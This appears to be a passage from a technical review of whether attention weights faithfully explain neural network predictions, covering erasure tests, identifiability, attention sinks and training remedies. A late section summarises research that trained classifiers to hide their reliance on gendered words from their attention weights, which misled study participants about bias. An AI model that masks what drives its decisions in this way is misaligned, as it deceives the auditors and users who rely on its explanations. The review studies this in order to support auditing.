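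Serrano and Smith first erased a single item. Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost equal. They also tested recurrent networks that attend to sentences. In 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, depending on the dataset, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision but erasing a random one did not. In 84.2% to 89.6%, neither changed it, which is a high share because these networks typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often support the same decision.

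The main test erases items in order, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changes. A good ranking should need few erasures. Serrano and Smith compared four:

- random order
- attention weight
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight
- that gradient multiplied by the weight

For every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention-weight ranking to change the decision in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In ten of the 16 networks, it needed fewer in more than half of all documents. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often worked slightly better. Ranking by attention weight alone usually beat random order but did much worse than both gradient-based rankings.

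These classifiers end in a linear layer and a softmax, so the gradient has a simple form. For class $j$ with probability $p_j$ and coefficients $\beta_j$, and an attended vector $h_t$ with weight $\alpha_t$, it is

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial \alpha_t} = p_j\Bigl(\beta_j^{\top}h_t - \sum_k p_k\, \beta_k^{\top}h_t\Bigr)$$

Multiplying this by $\alpha_t$ gives, up to a common factor, the item's contribution to class $j$ minus its average contribution to all classes. The ranking that did best in most cases therefore ordered items by contribution, which supports correcting the weights for what they multiply.

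The encoder made a large difference. Recurrent networks that attended to hundreds of words often kept their decision until a very large share of the words had been erased, much later than networks that mixed only neighbouring words. In networks with no encoder, weights did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for averaging networks. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the test on ordinary recurrent networks and also found that decisions changed late, except in question answering, where erasing words by weight changed the answer quickly.

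Counting the erasures needed to change a decision works only when the output is a decision that is neither too easy nor too hard to change. As Serrano and Smith point out, almost any erasure might change the output of a language model that chooses among thousands of words. A forecast of a lactate level has no decision to change. For such outputs, the analyst has to measure the size of the change or the error.

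### CVTA's erasure test

Joshi and Hauskrecht ran an adapted erasure test on their intensive-care network, CVTA, using the Physionet data. For each forecast, they set the three largest of its 37 attention weights to zero in both branches, rescaled the others and measured the squared error. They repeated this with the three smallest weights.

Masking the top three raised the average squared error by 0.0417, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0415 to 0.0420. The unmasked error was about 0.0023, so the error grew almost twentyfold. Masking the bottom three changed it by about −0.00001. The effect varied greatly between outputs, as these errors in thousandths show:

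| Forecast variable | No masking | Top three masked | Bottom three masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 4.66 | 8.58 | 4.68 |
| Creatinine | 2.02 | 9.06 | 2.02 |
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 |

Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The test does show that the forecasts depend on the attended variables as a set, because moving weight from one variable to another would have changed nothing if they all supplied the same value.

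The contrast between removing the top-weighted and bottom-weighted variables is much weaker evidence, because arithmetic almost guarantees it. When variables are removed and the remaining weights are renormalised, the change in the attention layer's result contains the factor $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the total weight removed. In the creatinine forecast from the case study, the top three weights sum to 0.91, so the factor is about 10. The eight largest sum to 0.967, which leaves at most 0.0034 for the bottom three together, so their factor is at most about 0.0034. The first factor is therefore at least about 3,000 times the second, whatever the variables contain. A network that assigned its large weights arbitrarily would show a similar contrast, as long as its variables supplied different values.

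Rescaling may also exaggerate the increase in error. When 91% of the weight is removed, rescaling makes each remaining weight 11 times as large, and the layer may produce values that the rest of the network never received in training. This could be why the error for oxygen saturation grew more than a hundredfold.

A more informative test would compare rankings, as Serrano and Smith did. One could mask the three variables with the highest attention weights and see whether this hurts predictions more than masking three chosen at random or three chosen by gradient times weight. One could also compare sets with nearly equal total weight, to separate the effect of which variables are masked from the effect of how much weight is removed. Joshi and Hauskrecht report no such comparisons.

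The confidence interval is based on a sample of forecasts from a single trained network, so it does not show how much the result would vary after retraining. The test also covers only the part of each forecast that comes through attention, because CVTA adds the last observed value to the forecast directly and masking a weight does not remove it.

### Raising attention in language models

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested language models by adding attention. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain earlier context by attracting attention. They added a bonus $\delta$ to the score of each such token before the softmax, in every layer and attention head:

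$$a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j + \delta_j)}{\sum_l \exp(e_l + \delta_l)}, \qquad \delta_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{for articles, prepositions and punctuation}\\ 0 & \text{for other tokens}\end{cases}$$

The largest bonus, 2, multiplies the ratio of a chosen token's weight to an unchosen token's by about 7.4. Before interpreting the effects, Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had shifted. At a distance of five tokens, average attention to the chosen tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

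Changing the attention did not reliably improve performance. GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter LLaMA model showed no significant improvement at any distance. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. A three-billion-parameter LLaMA model got worse by up to 5.0 points, but this result comes from two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects a computation instead of controlling it, and that these tokens affect the output through the contents of their vectors.

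The null results are hard to interpret for two reasons. The check on attention covered only a distance of five tokens, while the predicted benefits concern distances of up to 90. The paper also reports the outcomes as changes in "degradation", but its only formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance, and it defines no separate measure of the models' predictions for this experiment.

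A second experiment placed four invented facts in a text and measured how often the model ranked the correct name above three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials, the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%, where guessing would give 25%. The models that lost more attention retrieved fewer facts, since attention fell by 81.7% in OPT, 89.7% in LLaMA and 91.8% in GPT-2 between distances of 5 and 80 tokens. This suggests that the retrieval results match what the fall in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya write that they run opposite to it. The better evidence for their view is that OPT and LLaMA retrieved more facts at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the spacing between the facts changed too.

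The study extends the debate from classifiers to models that generate text and intervenes on the weights directly. But it averages attention over all layers and heads, and that average is much cruder than the weights in a per-output table.

### Guiding a student translation model

For a translation network, an attribution map is a table of source tokens (inputs) against translated tokens (outputs). Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested such maps by taking them from a trained teacher model and giving them to an untrained student model. They reasoned that a map which captures how the teacher translates should help the student translate.

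They computed maps with eight attribution methods from two teachers, Marian-MT and the larger mBART. They then trained students on 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs, and combined the maps with the students' attention scores before the softmax. Multiplying the scores by the map worked best of the four ways they tried. The table gives results for German to English with multiplication inside the encoder. BLEU measures the overlap with a target translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

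| Map | Marian-MT, human translations | Marian-MT, its own translations | mBART, human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 24.9 |

The middle column of results comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it requires the student to reproduce the teacher's own output. Attention weights and Value Zeroing, which removes one token's value vector at a time, helped most in both Marian-MT settings. Random maps lowered the score for human translations to 23.0, and roughly diagonal maps lowered it to 21.6, so the gains depended on the pattern in the map.

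These gains do not show that attention is faithful, because the maps can reveal information about the correct translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compute each map with the full target translation visible and give it to the student during testing as well as training. They call this an oracle setting and treat the scores only as relative indicators. The selector in Jethani and colleagues' digit experiment revealed the answer in a similar way, by encoding the class in its choice of pixel. A map from a conventional word-alignment tool would be a useful control. It also depends on the target sentence but contains no information about the teacher, so any gain from it would show how much the student benefits from information about the target alone.

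Oddly, the maps helped in the encoder's attention, which links source tokens to one another, but mostly did harm in cross-attention, which links source tokens to the translation, as the maps do. Multiplying the cross-attention scores by the attention map gave 25.6, and replacing them with it gave 15.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's translation drifts away from the target sentence, so the map's fixed columns no longer match the words the student is producing. They also trained a separate Transformer to reconstruct each kind of map. How well it recovered the top three source tokens correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. The test thus favours maps that a Transformer can easily imitate, which gives attention weights an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

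With mBART, attention maps helped much less than Value Zeroing. Adding them, averaging them or using them as replacements left the German student slightly below its baseline. mBART's attention puts most of its weight on the last source token for every translated word, so the columns of the map are nearly identical and provide little information about which source word matters for which output.

### Comparing one output's weights with another's

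A table with separate columns claims that column $j$ describes output $j$ better than column $k$ does. The tests so far do not examine this claim. Total variation distance adds up the changes in all the classes, and CVTA's erasure test always masks a forecast's own top variables. Serrano and Smith named the comparison of an item's importance to several output classes as an unsolved problem. The procedure below is a proposal for testing the claim directly, not an established method:

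1. Remove each input group in turn under a stated rule, and record the absolute change $|I_{ij}|$ in every output $j$.
2. For each pair of outputs, compute $C_{jk}$, the rank correlation over input groups between the changes in output $j$ and the weights of output $k$.
3. Subtract the average correlation with other outputs' weights from the average correlation with an output's own weights.

For $M$ outputs, the resulting specificity score is

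$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j C_{jj} - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}$$

Absolute changes are appropriate because attention weights have no sign. Rank correlation does not depend on the outputs' units. The subtraction also cancels the effects of outputs whose changes are easy to predict from any weights, and of weights that predict the changes in every output fairly well.

In this invented example, a network has five input groups and two outputs:

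| Input group | Weight, output 1 | Change in output 1 | Weight, output 2 | Change in output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Spearman's rank correlation for five items is $1 - \sum d^2/20$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. For output 1, only D and E are in the wrong order, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and the correlation is 0.9. The four correlations are:

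| | Weights of output 1 | Weights of output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in output 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Changes in output 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Output 1's weights predict the changes in output 2 better than output 2's own weights do. An ordinary test would miss this because it uses only the 0.9 and 0.7, and both columns would pass. The average is 0.80 when each output is paired with its own weights and 0.85 when it is paired with the other output's, so $S = -0.05$. These weights show which inputs matter in general, but not which output they matter for.

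The score should be compared with that of a perfect table, in which each column ranks the inputs in the same order as the changes in its own output. Here the changes in the two outputs have a rank correlation of 0.8, so a perfect table would score $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If this ceiling is close to zero, the outputs depend on the inputs in nearly the same order, and the test cannot distinguish good columns from bad ones. A network that shares one set of weights among all its outputs always scores zero.

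The calculation for one record is short:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

def specificity(weights, change):
    # weights, change: (G, M) arrays, input groups by outputs, M >= 2
    m = weights.shape[1]
    c = spearmanr(np.abs(change), weights).statistic[:m, m:]
    own = np.trace(c) / m
    other = (c.sum() - np.trace(c)) / (m * (m - 1))
    return own - other
```

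For CVTA, the changes take 38 forward runs per patient, or 38,000 for 1,000 patients. To check whether the average score could be due to chance, one can randomly reassign the columns of weights to the outputs 1,000 times, each time using the same assignment for every patient. If many random assignments score as high as the correct one, the weights are not specific to their outputs.

In forecasting networks, most variables are good predictors of themselves, so a column that merely puts its largest weight on the forecast variable would score well. A second calculation should therefore compare the outputs in pairs, leaving out the two forecast variables each time. For lactate and creatinine, it would show whether the weights on the other 35 variables distinguish the two forecasts. Repeating both calculations with contributions in place of weights would show whether the correction makes the columns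 more specific or only improves the general ranking of inputs.

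## Why weights and influence come apart, and what training can change

An attention weight can fail a removal test for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Mixing of inputs, bypass paths and correlated inputs explain some failures, but weights can also mislead when none of these is present.

### The output head can undo the weights

A prediction depends on an attention weight only through its product with whatever it multiplies. Output 1 of the toy network had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A second network can reverse these weights and adjust its coefficients to keep the products the same:

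| Input | Weight, first network | Coefficient | Weight, second network | Coefficient | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.7 | 3/7 | 0.3 |

Both networks return 3.54 for the input (2, 1, 10), and their outputs match for every other input, even though input 1 has the largest weight in one network and the smallest in the other. The same adjustment works for any positive weights that sum to one. So if the weights are fixed, someone who doesn't know the coefficients can't infer anything about influence from the sizes of the weights.

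If the weights vary with the input, the two networks match only on some records. Suppose the second network adds a different constant to each attention score, which multiplies the three weights by 1/7, 1 and 7 before the softmax rescales them to sum to one. The two outputs agree for a record whose original weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For a record with original weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the new weights are 0.006, 0.045 and 0.948, and the second network's output is too small by a factor of 4.4. One network would fit data containing both records better than the other, so training determines the weights better when they vary a lot between records.

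An analyst can detect rescaling by comparing the weights with the sizes of the vectors they multiply. Large weights on small vectors partly cancel out, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for the separator token in BERT. Reporting contributions instead corrects for this: they are 0.14, 0.40 and 3.00 in both toy networks. In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests, contributions also identified influential tokens better than weights did.

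### Different weights with the same result

Rescaling changes the coefficients along with the weights. In a Transformer, different weights can also give the same result when nothing else changes. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the attention head's result determines them uniquely. Let $A$ be the matrix of weights over $N$ positions and $T$ the matrix of projected values, one row per position. The attention head returns $AT$. Adding a matrix $\tilde{A}$ to the weights makes no difference if

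$$\tilde{A}\,T = 0, \qquad \tilde{A}\,\mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad A + \tilde{A} \ge 0$$

The first condition keeps the result the same, the second keeps each row's sum at one, and the third rules out negative weights. $T$ has a rank of at most $d_v$, the length of a value vector, so each row of weights has at least $N - d_v - 1$ free directions. Softmax weights are all positive, so they can move at least a small step in each free direction, though the possible step is almost zero when one position has nearly all the weight. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so each row has at least one free direction at 66 tokens and at least 447 at 512 tokens.

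This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's, whose adversarial weights only had to preserve the prediction. Here the whole vector stays the same, so the change in weights cannot affect any later layer.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that $T$ maps to zero. For BERT, effective attention is identical to the raw weights in texts shorter than 64 tokens, and its correlation with them falls as texts get longer. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that is still a probability distribution.

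A small invented example shows a limit of effective attention. Three items have single-number values, so $N - d_v - 1 = 1$ and the weights can vary in one direction:

| Item | Value | Weight | Other weights with the same result | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three sets of weights give a result of 1. With the actual weights, deleting item B and holding the rest fixed lowers the result by 0.6, while deleting item C lowers it by 0.4. Effective attention instead gives C twice the weight of B and four times the contribution. It depends only on the values and the result, so it cannot recover the weights the layer used. It can show that some weight had no effect, but the actual contributions are a better guide to which item mattered.

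Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how the layer produces its weights. The scores are products of queries and keys, so the score matrix has a rank of at most $d_k$, the length of a key. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set required a score matrix of full rank, but the attention head could only reach a rank of 64, so it could produce none of them. The alternatives were random, and random matrices nearly always have full rank, so the test shows that producible alternatives are rare but doesn't rule them out.

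The restriction is weaker for a table with few outputs. With 37 output queries, the score matrix has 37 rows, so its rank can't exceed 37 and a rank limit of 64 excludes nothing. Comparing the number of items with the length of the value vectors is more useful here. If CVTA's value vectors have 128 entries and are linearly independent, its 37 variables are too few for this ambiguity to arise.

CAML has 1,485 positions in an average note and vectors of only 50 numbers, so each medical code's weights have at least 1,434 free directions. But CAML uses the same vectors $h_n$ as keys and values, and this makes its weights unique after all. Suppose attention vectors $u$ and $u'$ produce weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ and document vectors $v$ and $v'$. The definition of the softmax implies

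$$(u - u')^{\top}(v - v') = \mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, \alpha') + \mathrm{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, \alpha)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $v = v'$, the left side is zero, so both divergences are zero and the weights are the same. No other attention vector could produce the same document vector with different weights, as long as the encoder stays the same.

For ordinary Transformers, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest shorter keys, or value vectors as long as the longest text. With values of 512 numbers, the weights of a one-layer network were identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens. At a key length of 64, this design classified 87.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary one. With keys of a single number, the figures rose to 88.8% and 88.4%. These tasks evidently depend very little on attention, so the results are weak evidence of how the design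 would affect accuracy on harder ones.

### Weights have no sign

A passage can have a large weight because it counts against an output, like "pneumonia ruled out" in the medical-coding example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it and records the change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

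$$\Delta C = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus x^*)$$

A violation occurs when the score $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Since attention weights are always positive, they violate the test whenever removing the top input makes the network more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three removal rules: deleting the input, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a placeholder. These are some of the violation rates:

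| Score | Business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues take the third row as evidence that the missing sign is a main cause of the violations. But the scores in the last row have no sign either, and their violation rate was slightly lower on two tasks and much lower on news topics. The rate falls because a different input ranks first, one whose removal is more likely to reduce confidence. The gradient therefore helps both by adding a sign and by improving the ranking.

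Four older measures of faithfulness barely distinguished explanations that violated the test from those that didn't. These measures average over many inputs, so they can hide an error at the top of the ranking. Violations became more common for almost all methods as Liu and colleagues added layers to the classifiers. Even integrated gradients, which gives signed scores, had a violation rate of 4% on one network and 23% on another.

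The test counts even a tiny change in the wrong direction as a full violation, and its result can depend on the removal rule. For example, the toy network's large weight on input 3 for output 2 passes when the weights are frozen but fails when they are renormalised.

To extend the test to an input-by-output table, the analyst can run it on each column and compare the sign of the top entry with the sign of that input's influence on the output. The test is meaningful for signed contributions but not for raw weights, which don't indicate whether an input raises or lowers a lactate forecast. For codes that the network rejects, the analyst should also decide whether a positive entry means support for the code or for its rejection.

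### Weight on uninformative positions

Softmax weights must sum to one even when no input is relevant to an attention head. Many networks put the surplus on an attention sink, a position that carries little information about the input, such as the separator token in BERT's middle layers. Brunner and colleagues computed "effective attention" by removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the layer's output. The peak on the separator token disappeared, as did a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12, so most of the weight in those peaks had no effect on the output.

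A sink shows up as a position that has a large weight in most records and for most outputs but makes a small contribution, like the first token in the Llama model that Cunningham and Muça Cirone examined.

Removing a sink may not be safe. The language models tested collapsed when the removals by weight included sinks. One possible reason is that a sink adds nearly the same vector to every record, like a constant term in a regression. Later layers may rely on this vector even though it carries no information about the particular patient or text. Renormalised removal is even more misleading here because it magnifies the weights of all remaining inputs.

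It is better to keep the sink's row in the table, label it as a sink and use contributions for the other inputs. Deleting the row and rescaling the others hides how much of each output's weight went to the sink. Suppose that for output 1 the weights are 0.90 on the sink, 0.06 on heart rate and 0.04 on temperature, while for output 2 they are 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. After rescaling, both columns show 0.60 for heart rate and 0.40 for temperature, even though the layer averaged mostly the sink for output 1 and mostly real measurements for output 2.

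Sinks can be harder to recognise among named variables than among punctuation marks. A physician who found a large weight on an irrelevant laboratory value, for example, could easily think of a reason for it. The large weight on the irrelevant wind speed in the BaseAttentive test may be a sink.

### Weights that carry information themselves

So far, contributions have corrected the errors of raw weights, but they fail when the information is in the pattern of weights rather than in the attended values.

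Suppose an attention layer assigns a value of 1 to a fixed marker and a value of 0 to each of a patient's laboratory results. Abnormal results have the same attention score as the marker, and normal results have a score so low that their weight is practically zero. If $k$ results are abnormal, the marker's weight is $1/(1+k)$, which is also the layer's output. An output head can calculate $k$ from it.

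When there are three abnormal results, they and the marker each have a weight of 0.25. If one of the results becomes normal, the layer's output rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Each abnormal result therefore influences the output, even though the entire contribution comes from the marker. Multiplying the weights by their gradients also attributes the output entirely to the marker, because the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the attended value, which is zero for all the laboratory results. Here the raw weights are a better guide to influence than the corrected ones.

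CVTA uses its weights in a similar way. The time since a measurement can affect the forecast only through the weights, and the forecasts got worse when Joshi and Hauskrecht retrained the network without that time information. Bicarbonate's contribution describes what its value added, but not how the timing of the bicarbonate test shifted weight among all 37 variables.

An analyst can detect this problem by splitting the effect of changing an input into a part through the values and a part through the weights, as for the gates in a mixture of experts. If the part through the weights is large, the analyst needs to show it in a separate column of the table or report the results of removing inputs instead of contributions. A designer can also limit what the weights depend on, as Afchar and Hennequin did, or use the Granger-causal objective to discourage such encoding.

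### Attention heads that behave differently on different data

Studying an attention head on one dataset may not show what it does on another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples from Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper's tool displays a head's attention across a broad range of texts and breaks down each attention score into interacting features of the query and the key.

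Earlier work had identified an attention head that helps the model measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the same head also links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The vectors behind these three behaviours form separate clusters. The head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, an unexpected limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed.

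Behaviours that look different can also be the same behaviour. Another head seemed to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but on broader data it also picked out the relevant label in sentiment tasks and the right speaker in dialogues. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head always finds content marked as relevant and copies it, though they have examined only a few examples.

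In a third case, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the attention weight from the country's name to the foreign city was larger than the weight to any of the other four. Reading the weights as a measure of association would therefore wrongly suggest that the foreign city was the one most closely tied to the country.

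When processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the same head once put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a". An earlier head had taken information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity and added it to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia in the text, the weight fell to 0.08. With other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The weight thus reflected a mismatch between two countries rather than the word "a" itself.

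These case studies describe where the heads attend and what they copy, not how much they change the model's answers. They still give reason not to label an attention head once and use that label for all data. In a multi-output network, an analyst can measure how well weights and influence agree separately for groups of records, such as patients before and after surgery. If the agreement differs sharply between groups, the average hides at least two behaviours. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) made this kind of inspection easier for language models by making the tool available for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

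### Training a separate scale for each word

The remedies so far mostly correct the weights of a finished network. Training can also change the network so that its weights are more informative. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried to counteract mixing by giving every word in the vocabulary a scale that ignores context:

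$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight, and $s_{x_i}$ is the scale of the word $x_i$. In the simplest version, the network learns one number per word, multiplies the word's embedding by that number, and adds up the entries of the result to get the scale.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method on five datasets with five encoders. Accuracy stayed about the same. They then removed words from the text in order of importance, according to the weights or to the product of weight and gradient. These are the average results for the simplest version:

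| Ranking and type of attention | Decisions changed by removing the top word, without and with scaling | Words removed before the decision changes, without and with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, additive | 8.4%, 7.3% | 44%, 39% |
| Weight, dot product | 5.4%, 4.3% | 60%, 52% |
| Weight × gradient, additive | 11.7%, 14.0% | 32%, 17% |
| Weight × gradient, dot product | 8.2%, 11.8% | 41%, 21% |

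Chrysostomou and Aletras added another factor that the weights do not show, which gave the network a new way to rescale them. The raw weights improved slightly on one measure and got worse on the other. The large gains came from weight times gradient, which makes sense because the gradient includes the new scale.

Part of the gain may also have come from scaling making the network's decisions easier to change, rather than from better explanations. That would make every ranking look better on this measure. With scaling, decisions did change after fewer removals under most other explanation methods too, including integrated gradients.

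In a network with many outputs, the designer has to choose between one scale per word, shared by all outputs, and a separate scale for each pair of word and output. A shared scale doesn't show which output a word matters for. Separate scales for CAML's 51,917 words and 8,922 output codes would take 463 million parameters, about 75 times as many as the whole network has now.

### Keeping each vector close to its own word

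*Staying True to Your Word* addresses mixing more directly. It adds a word-level objective, which gives a recurrent network a reason to preserve each word's identity. One version penalises the distance between the encoder's vector $h_t$ and the word's embedding $e_t$:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version hides 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict them as well.

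This might help because the classifier's output head is linear, so its score for a text is the weighted average of the scores it would give each position alone. If all positions have nearly the same score, the weights hardly matter. This had happened in the ordinary network, where most individual vectors in a typical film review predicted the final decision almost as confidently as the full text did. In short film reviews, a single position gave the correct class an average probability of 0.71. The penalty lowered this to 0.59, as neutral words moved closer to an even 0.5.

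Predictions then depended much more on the weights. The table gives F1 scores and how many points they fell when the weights of the trained networks became uniform or shuffled:

| Task | F1, ordinary and tied | Fall with uniform weights | Fall with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2, 83.5 | 2.8, 7.0 | 5.0, 18.0 |
| Long film reviews | 88.3, 87.1 | 10.0, 56.2 | 13.4, 43.3 |
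| Newsgroup posts | 90.9, 91.4 | 9.8, 39.7 | 14.1, 43.2 |

A large fall in score is necessary for faithful weights but doesn't prove that they rank the inputs correctly. A network can depend heavily on its weights and still give a small weight to the word that contributes most. The fall also tended to be smaller in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers, uniform weights lowered the tied network's score on long film reviews by only 7.6 points.

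This approach suits multi-output networks because the penalty applies to the shared encoder, so one added loss makes positions easier to trace for every output. However, outputs that depend on combinations of inputs may lose accuracy.

### Training the weights on human annotations

If people mark the words that justify a label, training can push the weights towards those words. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for sentences in which one person or event affects or judges another. Their loss adds the divergence between an even distribution over the marked words, $A$, and the network's weights, $\hat{A}$:

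$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, \hat{A})$$

The test of the weights was how many words a person would have to check, in order of weight, to reach the word whose masking most reduced the network's confidence. On the first dataset, the average for correct predictions was 8.5 words with ordinary training, 2.1 with only 100 annotations, and 2.0 with all the annotations. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7%. In the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the ordinary network attended to "Medicare" and the one trained with annotations attended to "hurt".

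On the second dataset, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7%, and people preferred the new weights in 34.7% of comparisons and the old ones in 18.0%. But going down the list of words from the highest weight, it still took 17 words to find the most influential one. The words above it had 69% of the total weight, compared with 50% for a random order. The training made the weights more plausible but not faithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations were too long and included words the network did not need. The first dataset averaged fewer than two marked words per label, while the second averaged more than four.

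In a multi-output network, annotators would have to mark the inputs for each output separately, as researchers have done for medical codes. If they mark only which inputs matter overall, training will push all the columns towards the same ranking of inputs.

### Learning a map from attention to importance

One can also leave the original network unchanged and train a second network to interpret its attention weights. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes ExpNet, a small network that predicts whether people would mark a token as important. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, 12 from the token that summarises the text to this token and 12 in the opposite direction. It has 16 hidden units and 417 parameters.

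Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third, for every combination of sentiment, grammar and hate speech. A language model had written the training annotations for sentiment and grammar, but people annotated all the test data. This table gives the F1 scores for agreement with them:

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
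| Best of twelve older methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

For grammar, choosing tokens at random scored higher than all twelve older methods, and ExpNet's 95% confidence interval of ±0.079 extends almost down to the random score, so the grammar result is weak evidence for any of the methods.

More importantly, these scores measure plausibility. Mihaila prefers human annotations as a standard because removal tests create unnatural texts and networks can compensate for missing words. But ExpNet receives no information about what changes BERT's predictions. If BERT relied on a word that no annotator would mark, ExpNet would learn to leave it out.

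The same small network could learn faithful scores if it were trained to predict measured influences. For several outputs, it would take the attention weights between one input and one output and predict how removing that input changes that output. Schwab and Karlen's CXPlain already trains a network on similar targets, without using attention. It is still unknown whether attention weights contain enough information to predict influence on new records. Testing this would show directly how useful they are as explanations.

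### Training for misleading weights

Training can also make weights less faithful. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a network to put little weight on chosen words while still relying on them. One classifier used words such as "she" and "Mr." to help distinguish surgeons from other physicians. The training cut the weight on these words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without the words, accuracy would have been about 93%. The altered weights also led participants in a study to believe that biased classifiers did not use gender.

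Accuracy sometimes fell substantially. When a recurrent network judged film reviews with an unrelated sentence attached, hiding the weight on the review lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

Pruthi and colleagues found that the networks compensated partly by mixing information into neighbouring positions and partly by making the vectors of the hidden words longer. Contributions can reveal the longer vectors but not the mixing. An auditor who suspects that a developer has manipulated the weights should change the words in the input and measure how the predictions change, because this test does not rely on the weights.

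## Medical coding and user studies: what the explanations are worth in use

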